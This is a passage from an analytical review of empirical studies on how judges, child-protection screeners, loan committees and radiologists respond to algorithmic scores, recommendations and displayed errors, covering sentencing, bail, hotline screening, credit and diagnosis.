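Bushway and colleagues attribute the differences between offences to judges' experience. Many of the judges in their data had previously sat in Maryland's lower courts, where property crimes are a large part of the work. They would already have known roughly what the usual sentence for a theft was and had little need for a worksheet. Violent crimes are less common than drug crimes, and their worksheet has an extra step and a grid with about twice as many cells, so a judge is less likely to notice that the recommendation is wrong.

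This explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. The researchers tested whether errors mattered less for offences that the same court had handled more often that year, and describe the support as mixed. Their results for violent offences partly contradict the theory, since judges followed low errors more closely when the offence was more familiar. The test also measured the court's recent caseload, not how long a judge had been on the bench. By caseload, property offences were even less familiar than violent ones, averaging 10 similar cases compared with 13. The explanation for property crime therefore depends on experience in the lower courts, which the data do not cover.

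### Reliance, but not necessarily anchoring

The worksheet showed the points and the facts of the case along with the recommendation, so a judge with a copy of the grid could have checked the recommendation. But nine in ten worksheets were correct, and checking them all would have taken time that a judge might reasonably have spent on something else.

It would also have been sensible for judges to follow an unchecked worksheet quite closely, because errors were rare and their spread was small compared with the differences between cases. By a rough calculation from those figures, a judge who knew only the recommendation, and could not tell good worksheets from bad, should have expected the correct recommendation to rise by about 0.95 months for each additional month on the worksheet. Judges know other things about a case, so they should give the worksheet less weight. How much less depends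 on how good their other information is, which the data do not show. A pass-through of half is therefore compatible with both anchoring and sensible reliance.

The ratio c/b may also understate how much judges rely on correct worksheets. Suppose judges follow the worksheet completely unless they notice a mistake, and they notice half of the mistakes. The average pass-through would be half, but judges would follow the worksheet completely in the 90 percent of cases without errors. If judges behave this way, small errors should pass through more fully than large ones, because they are harder to spot. The estimates for high errors in drug cases fit this pattern. The first wrongly added months lengthened sentences by about as much as correct months, and the effect per month shrank as errors grew, though the decline was not statistically significant. Low errors showed the opposite pattern, with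 larger mistakes having more effect per month.

Some of the extra time disappeared after sentencing. In drug cases, each wrongly added month lengthened the sentence by 6 days but time in prison by only about 3. For violent and property offences, the errors had no detectable effect on time served. The published version of the study, *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012), concludes that the net effect on time served appears small because parole boards counteract what remains of the guidelines' influence. Still, copying mistakes that raised the number in drug cases raised it by about 30 months on average, which at 3 days a month means about three more months in prison.

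### Sentences without a recommended range

Every judge in the Maryland study had a recommendation, so the errors in those recommendations cannot show what sentences judges would have given without one. In a 2025 law review article, Merchant compared federal sentences for similar crimes with and without a guideline range. Some crimes in federal court have no guideline of their own. These include state offences, such as child abuse, that federal prosecutors charge because they took place on tribal land. The judge can either use the guideline for a similar crime, such as assault, or decide without one.

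In 41 cases of physical child abuse, sentences averaged 46.9 months when the judge used no guideline range and 23.3 months when the judge borrowed one. Sentences without a range also varied more, even among cases of similar severity. For child endangerment, sentences were longer with a range, averaging 16.1 months compared with 8.7 months without one, but a single 120-month sentence accounts for the difference. The other 13 cases with a range averaged about 8 months.

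These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of a range because judges chose whether to borrow one. In 63 percent of the physical-abuse cases with a range, the lawyers had already named the guideline in a plea agreement. If lawyers and judges were more willing to treat milder abuse as assault, sentences with a range would be shorter even if the range had no influence. Merchant tried to adjust for severity, but most of the groups without a range then had only one or two cases. Judges without a range still had a number available, the maximum sentence under state law, which for child neglect in Oklahoma is life imprisonment.

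### A data fault at the Allegheny hotline

Errors in the displayed number were much more common at Allegheny's child-protection hotline than on Maryland's worksheets. Live searches of the county's databases sometimes gave the tool a zero instead of the true value, including for families' past contact with child protection.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared displayed scores with assessed scores in a 2022 analysis of 10,946 reports from the 17 months after the launch. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation. The two scores matched for only 22 percent of reports. The displayed score was too low for 53 percent and too high for 24 percent, though usually not by much. The fault affected the "mandatory screen-in" flag more severely. Of the 2,849 reports that should have shown it, 1,958 did not.

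Not all of these differences were necessarily faults. The researchers calculated the assessed score afterwards, from records that staff had sometimes updated since the call. If the county had since identified a different adult as the likely perpetrator, for example, the displayed score could have been correct given what anyone knew at the time.

### Decisions before and after the launch

In their first analysis, from 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in about 45 percent of reports both before and after the launch, but after it they investigated more of the reports with the highest assessed scores and fewer of those with low or moderate scores. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory flag, the screen-in rate rose from 58 to 71 percent.

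The 2022 analysis found a similar shift in a different sample with higher screen-in rates. The rate rose from 65 to 77 percent for reports that qualified for the flag and fell from 61 to 49 percent for the others. Rates in 2015 were close to those in the months of 2016 before the launch, which makes it less likely that the shift had already begun.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then used a logistic regression to separate the effect of the score from that of the flag. Before the launch, each additional point on the assessed score added 0.064 to the log odds that staff would screen a report in, which raises the odds by about 7 percent. This slope barely changed after the launch (by −0.002). But the term for reports that qualified for the flag rose by 1.170, which means that their odds of being screened in more than tripled relative to those of other reports. Most of the change was therefore a jump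 at the top of the scale, although further checks suggested that the slope also became steeper among high scores.

The on-screen flag cannot fully explain this jump, because more than two-thirds of the reports that qualified for the flag were displayed without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most of these reports still had fairly high displayed scores, which might have been enough to prompt an investigation. They also suggest that the tool's introduction may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. If so, part of the jump did not depend on what the tool displayed for a given report.

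### Did staff notice the wrong scores?

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, but only around 30 percent of the rest. If staff had relied on the display alone, the two groups would have had the same chance of an investigation. Overall, decisions tracked the assessed score, which staff could not see, better than the displayed score.

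Staff also investigated about 30 percent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those with the lowest assessed scores. Reports that qualified for the mandatory flag had about the same screen-in rate whatever the display showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff seem to have had more trouble recognising when a score was too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated reports with overstated scores much like those with correct ones.

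A corrective override is a departure from a displayed score that was wrong. An override can be corrective even if nobody noticed the error. A supervisor who rejected a third of all flags at random would also reject about a third of the mistaken ones. Evidence that staff notice errors would be that they override wrong scores more often than correct ones.

In the 2020 analysis, staff screened out 34 percent of all the reports displayed as mandatory to screen in and 43 percent of those flagged by mistake, even though overriding a flag required a supervisor's approval. The difference is in the right direction, but it could be chance. The 2022 analysis contained only 41 reports with a mistaken flag, and if the 43 percent comes from a similar number, its margin of error is about 15 points.

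The 2022 analysis compared these 41 reports with similar reports that correctly had no flag. The mistakenly flagged reports had about 2.4 times the estimated odds of being screened in (p = 0.02, above the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01). When staff screened them in, investigators were less likely to offer services to the family or reopen an old case. De-Arteaga and colleagues read this as a hint of automation bias, with mistaken flags leading to some unnecessary investigations.

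The two results are compatible. Staff may have investigated reports with mistaken flags less often than those with correct flags, but more often than they would have without any flag. This would happen if they relied partly on the flag and partly on their own reading of the case. But 41 reports are too few to measure how much they relied on each.

### Why the fault cannot measure anchoring

In Maryland, errors in copying from a grid were close to random, but Allegheny's fault mainly affected families with records on file, because a search that returns zero by mistake has no effect when the correct answer is also zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues confirmed that the errors were related to the type of case by training models that predicted them, from other data on each report, considerably better than chance.

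This does not undermine the finding that staff did not follow the display blindly. Staff who looked only at the displayed score would treat all reports showing a 12 alike, however the 12 was produced. If staff treat such reports differently, they must be using other information.

The error pass-through, c, is harder to estimate. Suppose that staff screen in 50 of 100 reports whose assessed score of 15 was displayed correctly, and 60 of another 100 whose assessed score of 15 was displayed as a 9. The low number may still have prevented investigations, because the families in the second group may have more worrying histories than the score captures. If staff would have screened in 75 of those reports with the correct score on display, the fault prevented 15 investigations, but if they would have screened in 60 anyway, it prevented none. The data fit both possibilities, so c could be large or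 zero.

Reports whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in, compared with reports that had the same assessed score displayed correctly. Nobody thinks a low number makes staff more worried about a child, so these reports must have been more serious. The comparison does not show how many more of these reports staff would have investigated if they had seen the right number.

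Reproducing the fault would have helped De-Arteaga and colleagues with this, because they could have identified which pre-launch reports would have had understated scores and seen how staff handled those reports without a score. But neither they nor the county managed to reproduce it.

Instead, the researchers checked what happened after staff screened a report in. Investigators were much more likely to offer services or reopen an old case when the score had been too low, which supports the view that these families needed attention. The researchers conclude that staff avoided errors of omission. The evidence shows that staff avoided some, but it comes only from reports that they did investigate, so it reveals little about any children whose reports staff closed because the score was too low. The measure is also more likely to pick out families with long histories, since the county can only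 reopen a case if there was one before, and the fault tended to hide that kind of history.

The pattern was weaker for scores that were too high. Staff were slightly more likely to screen in these reports than correctly scored ones, with odds about 1.2 times as high, but investigators were no less likely to find that the families needed services. So there is little sign that overstated scores caused unnecessary investigations, apart from the possible effect of the mistaken flags.

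### Overrides and racial disparities

The researchers also asked what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, errors included. It would have screened in 66 percent of reports involving Black children and 51 percent of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. Staff who used the tool screened in 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points, the same gap as before the launch.

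De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear difference by race in how staff responded to scores, and they attribute the smaller gap to the other information that staff considered. They also found that the tool left racial disparities in screening unchanged, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues found a reduction in the same county. The two teams used different methods and samples, and De-Arteaga and colleagues had no comparison group unaffected by the tool.

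### Access to the original records

Hotline staff could recognise some wrong scores because the fault affected only the tool's inputs. The county's database still had the correct information, and staff could look at it while considering a report. If the tool had counted none of a child's six earlier reports, a screener who opened the file would have seen all six. Staff had also heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use.

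An error in the database itself would have been much harder to catch. If someone had entered a father's criminal record under the wrong name, the screener would have read the same mistaken record that the tool used, so the score would have seemed correct.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff also knew how to use the records, because the county had trained them to screen calls before the tool existed. People hired later might rely on the score more, because they have never screened calls without it. The study cannot show whether this happened, because it covers only the first 17 months, when experienced staff probably still made most decisions.

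De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs alongside the score might have exposed the fault, since a screener could have noticed a zero listed for a family she knew well. But it could also have made things worse, because staff might have trusted the list as a summary of the file and stopped opening the file itself, the only place on their computers where they could have found the correct numbers.

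## Whether people respond to the number or to the action attached to it

Allegheny's data fault made many displayed scores too low and removed the "mandatory screen-in" flag from most of the reports that should have shown it. A supervisor who closed one of these reports might have been reacting to the low number or to the missing flag.

Many tools combine a number with a band and an action. A screen might show a score of 18, colour it red, label it "very high" and recommend an investigation. The number comes from a statistical model, but people choose where red begins and what staff should do about a red score. Researchers look for cases where one part of the display changes and the others stay the same, or almost the same, to find out which part affects decisions.

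### Two defendants one step apart

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. A pretrial officer used a checklist about the defendant's record, current charge and circumstances to give them a score from 0 to 24. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes. The judge could hear the risk level but not the score. From June 2011, state law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones.

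Two defendants with almost the same record might score 13 and 14, with the judge receiving a recommendation for release only for the defendant who scored 13. If judges release many more people at 13 than at 14, the small difference in risk is unlikely to fully explain the gap.

Researchers call this design a regression discontinuity. They fit one line to the release rates below the cut-off and another to the rates above it, extend both lines to the cut-off, and measure the gap. Suppose judges release 33 percent of defendants scoring 11, 32 percent of those scoring 12 and 31 percent of those scoring 13. If the trend continued, they would release 30 percent of those scoring 14. If they actually release 18 percent, the estimated drop is 12 percentage points. This estimate applies to people near the cut-off, and judges might respond differently to a recommendation for someone who scores 3.

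In Kentucky, more than the recommendation changed at the cut-off. A checklist score moves in whole steps, and a serious answer adds more than a minor one, so people on either side of a cut-off can differ in an important way. About 40 percent of defendants just below the high-risk cut-off had a prior felony conviction, compared with about 60 percent just above it. The risk level also changed at that score, so the judge heard "moderate" for a defendant just below it and "high" for one just above.

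After the law took effect, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for defendants just below the cut-off than for those just above it. That difference combines the effects of the recommendation, the label and the defendants' felony records. A finer-grained score would make defendants on either side of the cut-off more alike, but it would not separate the effect of the label from that of the recommendation if both still changed at the same point.

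### What changed in June 2011

The timing of Kentucky's new law offers a way round this problem. The state has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. The checklist that Albright studied was in use for almost 12 weeks before the law. During those weeks, judges could already hear the risk level, and the same difference in felony records existed at the cut-off, but there was no recommendation.

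Albright therefore took the difference between the jumps before and after the law, a method called difference-in-discontinuities. She used about 131,000 cases, leaving out offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest. The table shows how much more often judges waived money bail just below each cut-off than just above it, in percentage points.

| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Change |
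|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (label and recommendation change) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate (only the label changes) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Her first estimate of the recommendation's effect is the 6.2-percentage-point change at the upper cut-off. Judges waived money bail for 16 percent of defendants who scored 14, so the change is an increase of about 40 percent in that rate.

The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had not been hearing the levels before, part of the 6.2 points would come from the label. Albright used the lower cut-off to estimate how often judges had used the levels before the law. The recommendation at that cut-off was the same on both sides after the law, and there was none on either side before it, so only the label could have produced a jump in either period. The jump before the law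 was 80 percent as large as the jump after it (7.9 compared with 9.9), which suggests that judges had been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases.

At the upper cut-off, the label's full effect could then be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. The law would have introduced a fifth of that, or at most 1.6 points. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of 30 to 40 percent. Albright's March 2024 draft put the effect on these marginal cases at 50 percent.

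The true uncertainty is wider than this range. The calculation attributes the whole jump at the lower cut-off to the label. If half of that jump came from differences in defendants' records instead, the same arithmetic would allow an effect as small as 2 points. On the other hand, before the law, judges waived money bail for 18 percent of defendants scoring 13, barely more than the 16 percent at 14. The 6.5-point jump therefore depends heavily on lines fitted to a few cases with other scores. If the real jump was smaller, the recommendation had a larger effect.

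Another method compares low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with all high-risk defendants instead of relying on the cut-off. Before the law, judges waived money bail for 31 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points overall, and by between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. At a score of 13, the increase was 10.1 points, noticeably larger than the cut-off method's estimate.

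This second comparison also includes any effect of judges newly hearing the risk level, so Albright looked separately at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that somebody with no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates is low-risk. Judges had waived money bail for 66 percent of this group, and that share still rose by about 15 percentage points.

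These results are good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but it did not determine them. Near the upper cut-off, judges still refused release without money bail to about seven in ten moderate-risk defendants. Judges could easily depart from the recommendation, since they only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Kentucky's judges, like Virginia's, also varied a great deal in how closely they followed such advice, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

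### Does a recommendation protect the judge from blame?

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a release less risky for the judge. In her model, a judge chooses the option with the lower expected cost to her own reputation:

cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

cost of release = chance that the release goes wrong × cost to the judge when it does

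Suppose that half of the defendants who receive money bail stay in jail, and that each detention damages the judge's reputation by 10 units. The expected damage from money bail is then 5 units. If a defendant has a 20 percent chance of committing a crime after release, and that crime would damage the judge's reputation by 30 units, the expected damage from release is 6 units, so she requires money bail. Suppose the legislature then recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the state's advice, and the damage falls to 20 units. The expected damage from release drops to 4 units, so she releases him, although her view of his risk has not changed.

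A recommendation can also make it riskier for decision-makers to disagree. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail later committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

Albright contrasts this account with the theory that a recommendation only tells the judge the defendant's risk level. Under that theory, judges who already knew the level would have had no reason to change their decisions, yet they changed them. This is a fair argument against the theory, but a recommendation can convey more than the risk level.

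A recommendation can add expert opinion about what a risk level means. A judge who hears that a defendant is "moderate" risk knows that this is between "low" and "high", but may not know whether 10 or 40 percent of such defendants miss court or get arrested again. A recommendation to release the defendant suggests that someone who studied the question found the risk acceptable. Judges may have good reason to listen to such advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges in their bail data did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

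A recommendation also conveys policy. About 90 percent of Kentucky's defendants were low-risk or moderate-risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. It set the cut-off at 14 instead, which told judges they had been much stricter than it wanted. A judge might follow the recommendation because she thinks elected lawmakers should set bail policy, whether or not anyone would blame her for a bad outcome.

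The misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors do not help to choose between these explanations, because the recommendation both gave judges some protection from blame for releasing them and signalled that the state wanted them released. The current abstract of Albright's paper says more broadly that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions" and affect preferences as well as predictions. This allows for explanations other than blame, including the small inconvenience of having to give a reason.

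### Evidence that could separate blame from advice

Elections provide one test because they change how much a mistake could hurt a judge without changing the information about risk or policy in the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election in competitive partisan races became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

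This supports the blame explanation, because judges' knowledge of risk does not rise and fall with elections. But voters may like judges who detain dangerous people, with or without a recommendation. If judges are protecting themselves from blame, they should also follow release recommendations more often before an election, at least where the public would accept the recommendation as an excuse.

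A trial could test the explanations more directly by varying who can see the recommendation. Every judge would receive the same advice, but in half of the cases it would also go into the public court file. Private advice can inform a judge about risk and policy, but it gives her little to point to if a release goes wrong. A much larger effect in the public cases would therefore favour the blame explanation, and equal effects would count against it.

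Researchers can also study what happens when an agency withdraws its recommendations. Albright reports that Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell 50 percent after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. If officials had only learned from the recommendations that certain people were safe to release, they might have kept releasing them. The fall fits the blame explanation better, but it also fits the policy explanation, since officials could have taken the removal as a sign that the agency wanted fewer releases. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the removal may not account for the whole fall.

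### Labels and colours with no official advice

A risk label can influence people even when it comes with no recommended action. In *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*, Cowgill (2018) used a regression discontinuity to compare defendants in Broward County, Florida, on either side of the cut-offs between labels from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. Albright cites his results as evidence that changing the label affects criminal proceedings even when the underlying risk is nearly the same. In her own Kentucky study, she instead tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation from that of the label.

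Haim and Vaithianathan looked for a similar effect in the western county whose morning teams could see a score. The county deliberately did not attach an action to any of the display's five colour bands, but a team might still take red to mean "investigate". The colour changed when the predicted probability of removal passed 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.73.

Haim and Vaithianathan found no effect at most cut-offs. When the band changed from "very low" to "low", teams unexpectedly screened in fewer reports. When it changed from orange to red, teams screened in more reports and sent more to formal investigation. The researchers describe these effects as modest and show them in graphs.

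The rise at the red cut-off makes sense if teams treated red as a recommendation. The fall at the lowest cut-off is puzzling, because a label that indicates more risk should not make a team less worried. Both results may be due to chance. Four cut-offs and two outcomes make eight comparisons, and if colour had no effect, there would be up to a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level.

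Some reports also count towards two cut-offs, because the researchers used every report within 0.10 of each cut-off. For example, a report with a probability of 0.32 counts towards both 0.25 and 0.40. If straight lines fit the decisions poorly where the two ranges overlap, they could produce a false jump at both cut-offs.

Haim and Vaithianathan could use Albright's method as a check, since they also have scores for reports from before the launch, but they do not report doing so. If screening rates already jumped at 0.73 in those earlier reports, red could not be the reason. If the jump appeared only after the launch, and only in morning sessions, that would greatly strengthen the case that colour has an effect.

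Even a clear jump might not be due to the colour alone. The display also includes a number from 1 to 20, and Haim and Vaithianathan describe one cut-off as lying between scores of about 14 and 15. If the number and the colour change at the same point, a team reviewing a report just above that cut-off sees a higher number as well as a new colour. To separate the two effects, a county could move the cut-off for red in a random half of meetings and leave the numbers unchanged. Some reports with a score of 17 would then appear in red and others in orange.

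### Allegheny's high-risk alert

At the top of Allegheny's scale, a "high-risk protocol" alert replaces the number and makes an investigation the default.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool raised screening rates mainly for reports scoring 18 to 20, which usually qualify for the alert. Racial disparities also fell most in this range, where the gap in screening rates between reports involving Black and white children shrank by 6.0 percentage points, or 65 percent. Across all scores, the gap among reports with the same score shrank by 3.1 points. The researchers conclude that the alert played an important part and warn that a tool without such a default might have different effects.

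Their conclusion is plausible, but the study does not separate the alert's effect from the number's. It compares high-scoring reports before and after August 2016, when the county introduced the number and the recommendation together. The gap also narrowed somewhat among low and medium scores, where screeners usually saw only a number. And the researchers sorted reports by the score from a later version of the tool, so for some reports in the 18-to-20 group, screeners saw a lower score and no alert.

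The data fault makes it even harder to credit the alert. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the fault affected only a small fraction of reports, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that most reports that qualified for the flag in the first 17 months did not display it. Those months make up almost half of the post-launch period that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied.

The rule that the alert appears only when a child in the household is under 16 could provide a better test. Suppose two reports score 18, but the youngest child is 15 in one and 16 in the other. The screener sees an alert for the first and the number 18 for the second. Staff might treat a 15-year-old differently anyway, so researchers would also need to compare the same ages among reports scoring 17, where neither age triggers an alert. If the difference between the ages is 4 percentage points at a score of 17 and 14 percentage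 points at 18, the alert would account for about 10 percentage points. This would measure the combined effect of the recommendation, the default and the missing number, since all three depend on the same rule.

### When the number and the recommendation arrive together

The Dane County and Utah trials provided or withheld the PSA's scores and recommendation together, so their results measure the combined effect of the two. Before-and-after studies cannot separate these effects either. One example is *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, which uses more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County introduced COMPAS.

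To separate the number from the recommendation, a trial would need four groups. Suppose that it produced these release rates:

| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 40% | 49% |
| Number | 43% | 50% |

Showing judges both the number and the recommendation raises the release rate by 10 percentage points. The number alone raises it by 3 and the recommendation alone by 9. The combined effect is less than the sum of 12 because the two overlap. A judge who sees "release" can infer that the score is probably low, so she learns less from the number. For the same reason, there is no single correct way to divide the 10 points between the two. The number adds 3 points when it is shown alone but only 1 when the judge already has the recommendation.

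A trial with only two groups, one given neither the number nor the advice and one given both, would find the 10-point increase but could not show that most of it would remain without the number. A court might then attribute the increase to the accuracy of the prediction when it came mainly from the court's own advice.

The child-protection trials in Colorado come closer to measuring the effect of the number alone, because they gave teams a score with no official action attached. Teams in *Better Together?* did not investigate more of the high-scoring children when they could see the scores, whereas Utah's judges moved towards the PSA's recommendations. Albright's results suggest that the recommendation may be part of the reason for this difference. But judges and child-protection teams also differ in many other ways, including what they know about a case and how many people make the decision.

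The distinction also matters when a county changes its policy. Suppose its court has tested a tool that recommends release for scores up to 3 and now wants to raise the cutoff to 4. The formula and its accuracy stay the same, but judges will see different advice for every defendant who scores 4. The earlier trial compared judges who had the old advice with judges who had none, so it cannot show how judges will treat those defendants under the new policy.

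## When the score arrives after the person has formed a view

Agencies decide what the screen shows and when officials see the score. A supervisor who sees a high score, such as 19, before she opens a family's file may look for signs of danger, while one who sees a low score, such as 3, may only skim it. If she has already read the file and written down that the case should be closed, the score can still make her reconsider, but it can't affect her first reading.

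People organise their work around an early score. In one mammography programme, radiologists could see on their worklist whether an AI system had tagged an examination as normal. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some read all the "normal" examinations in the software with AI support, then switched to other software for the rest. The tag therefore affected how they read a mammogram before they had looked at it.

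Asking for a judgment before showing the score also helps researchers. When a supervisor records a decision, sees the score and decides again, researchers can compare her two decisions on the same report. The difference measures the score's influence in that case, provided that her first decision is the one she would have made if no score were coming. But if she knows a score is coming, she might read the file more carefully, or less carefully because she can change her mind later.

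### Credit committees in Colombia

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, designed a randomised trial that measures the effect of expecting a score separately from the effect of seeing it. They worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured loans to businesses without audited accounts. A loan officer visits each business and estimates its finances, for instance by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunchtime.

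A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then reviews the file. It can approve a loan and set the amount, reject the application, send the officer back for more information, or refer the case to a regional manager. Referrals and extra visits take up the bank's time, but committee members earn the same bonus on a loan no matter who approves it. So they have little financial reason to decide difficult cases themselves.

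The bank's new score estimated the chance of default, using only information that was already in the file. During a four-month pilot at eight branches, a research assistant sat in on the meetings and randomly assigned each application to one of three groups as the discussion began:

- For 335 applications, the committee decided without a score.
- For 563, the committee saw the score at the start.
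- For 523, the committee recorded an interim decision, saw the score, and then made a final decision. Its members knew from the start that the score was coming.

Committees approved or rejected 89 percent of applications when they saw no score, 93 percent when they saw the score before forming a view, and 95 percent when they saw it afterward. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

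They rarely changed an interim decision after seeing the score:

| Interim decision | Applications | Changed after the score appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 483 | 1 (referred to the manager) |
| Reject | 8 | 0 |
| Collect more information | 20 | 0 |
| Refer to the manager | 12 | 7 (approved) |

That is 8 changes in 523 applications, or 1.5 percent. No approval became a rejection, or the reverse.

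These counts leave out changes in loan size, which is mostly what committees decide because they reject almost nobody. Paravisini and Schoar found no significant effect on the average amount approved before or after the score appeared. But increases and cuts could have cancelled out, so the score may have changed more than 1.5 percent of decisions.

### Separating information from incentives

The trial splits the display effect into two parts. As before, D(0) is the decision without a score and D(1) the decision with one. If I is the interim decision, then:

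D(1) − D(0) = [I − D(0)] + [D(1) − I]

The first bracket is the effect of expecting a score, and the second is the effect of learning it. If scores worked only by providing information, committees would do best to wait for the score before thinking hard, and would often revise their interim decisions. If scores worked only through incentives, committees would settle more cases before seeing the score and would not change their decisions afterwards.

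After adjusting for the type of application, Paravisini and Schoar found that expecting a score increased committees' share of settled cases by 3.9 percentage points. The total increase after the score appeared was 5.2 points, so about three-quarters of it came before anyone had seen the score.

Committees also spent longer on each application when they could see a score or expected one, adding about 46 seconds to the average of 4.7 minutes without one. The extra time went mainly to applications that needed long discussions. Recording two decisions did not take detectably longer than making one with the score already visible.

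Nobody's pay depended on the score, so the researchers looked for other reasons expecting it would matter. An officer might be less willing to overstate a friend's creditworthiness if colleagues were about to see an independent estimate. Members might also want to look like good judges of risk. The trial cannot distinguish between these motives.

The three-quarters figure is uncertain. The estimated effect of expecting a score, 3.9 points, has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the true effect could be very small. The interim decisions were also provisional, while the group without scores made only final decisions, and a committee may find it easier to approve a difficult loan provisionally than finally. A fourth group that recorded a provisional decision with no score to follow would have shown how much this mattered.

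The results over time also fit the incentive explanation poorly. In the first month, scores raised the share of settled cases by 8 points, but by the third month the gap had vanished because committees were settling more of the cases without scores too. Paravisini and Schoar think that members had learned to infer the score from the file. That would have given them information, but still no reason to expect that a score would appear and reveal a poor judgment. Or members may have become used to settling difficult cases. In either case, something other than the incentive could raise output.

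The additional decisions do not seem to have been worse. In the control group, 9.5 percent of borrowers were in default after a year, compared with about 9 percent in each of the groups with scores. A comparison with eight similar branches outside the pilot suggests that defaults fell by 1.2 percentage points, though the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

### Radiologists who committed first

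At the bank, whether committees saw the score before or after forming a view made no clear difference to how many cases they settled. Paravisini and Schoar do not report whether loan amounts followed the score more closely when committees saw it first. That comparison would be a better test of anchoring, in which a displayed number influences people more than its information warrants.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared agreement under the two orders. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. An AI tool gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their diagnoses before seeing the output and could then revise their diagnoses.

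Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's in 91 percent of cases when they saw its output first and 89 percent when they saw it after forming their own view (one-sided p = 0.04). The AI flagged 11 percent of findings, and both groups easily agreed with it about most of the rest. The gap was wider for flagged findings, of which radiologists reported 71 percent when they saw the flag first and 65 percent when they saw it second.

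The researchers also found that diagnoses jumped at the 60 percent threshold, by 24 percentage points in the group that saw the flags immediately and by 11 points in the group that committed first. Most of the 11-point jump cannot be due to the flags, because that group made nearly all its diagnoses before seeing them. The effect of an early flag is therefore probably closer to 13 points, the difference between the groups, than to 24.

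Radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis hardly ever changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI. These radiologists were correct on 90 percent of findings and the AI on 94 percent, measured against the majority view of a panel of radiologists. Because a finding is either present or absent, one side is right in every disagreement, and these figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the cases where they still disagreed.

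The radiologists seem to have become more committed to their mistaken first views. They may also have distrusted the tool, but distrust alone would not explain why the group that saw its output first followed it more.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output first were not much more accurate than those who committed to an answer before seeing it, because they followed both good and bad advice more often. On the findings with the most reliable answers, those who saw the output first were right 96 percent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94 percent for those who committed first. When the AI was wrong, they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent. With so few radiologists, these differences could easily be due to chance.

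Order mattered less for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67 percent of these when the flag came first and 65 percent when it came second, perhaps because they examined the X-ray closely in either case. If hotline supervisors also examine urgent reports closely regardless of when they see the score, timing might matter most for routine reports.

### Newer experiments with doctors

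In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4, and varied when the physicians saw its analysis. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then read the model's analysis and critique, and had to either keep or revise each answer.

Physicians scored 85 percent on average when they saw the model's analysis first and 82 percent when they formed their own view first. This result does not establish which order was better overall, since the true difference could plausibly range from 8 points in favour of seeing the model's analysis first to 2 points against. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). That test treats several cases from the same physician as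 independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

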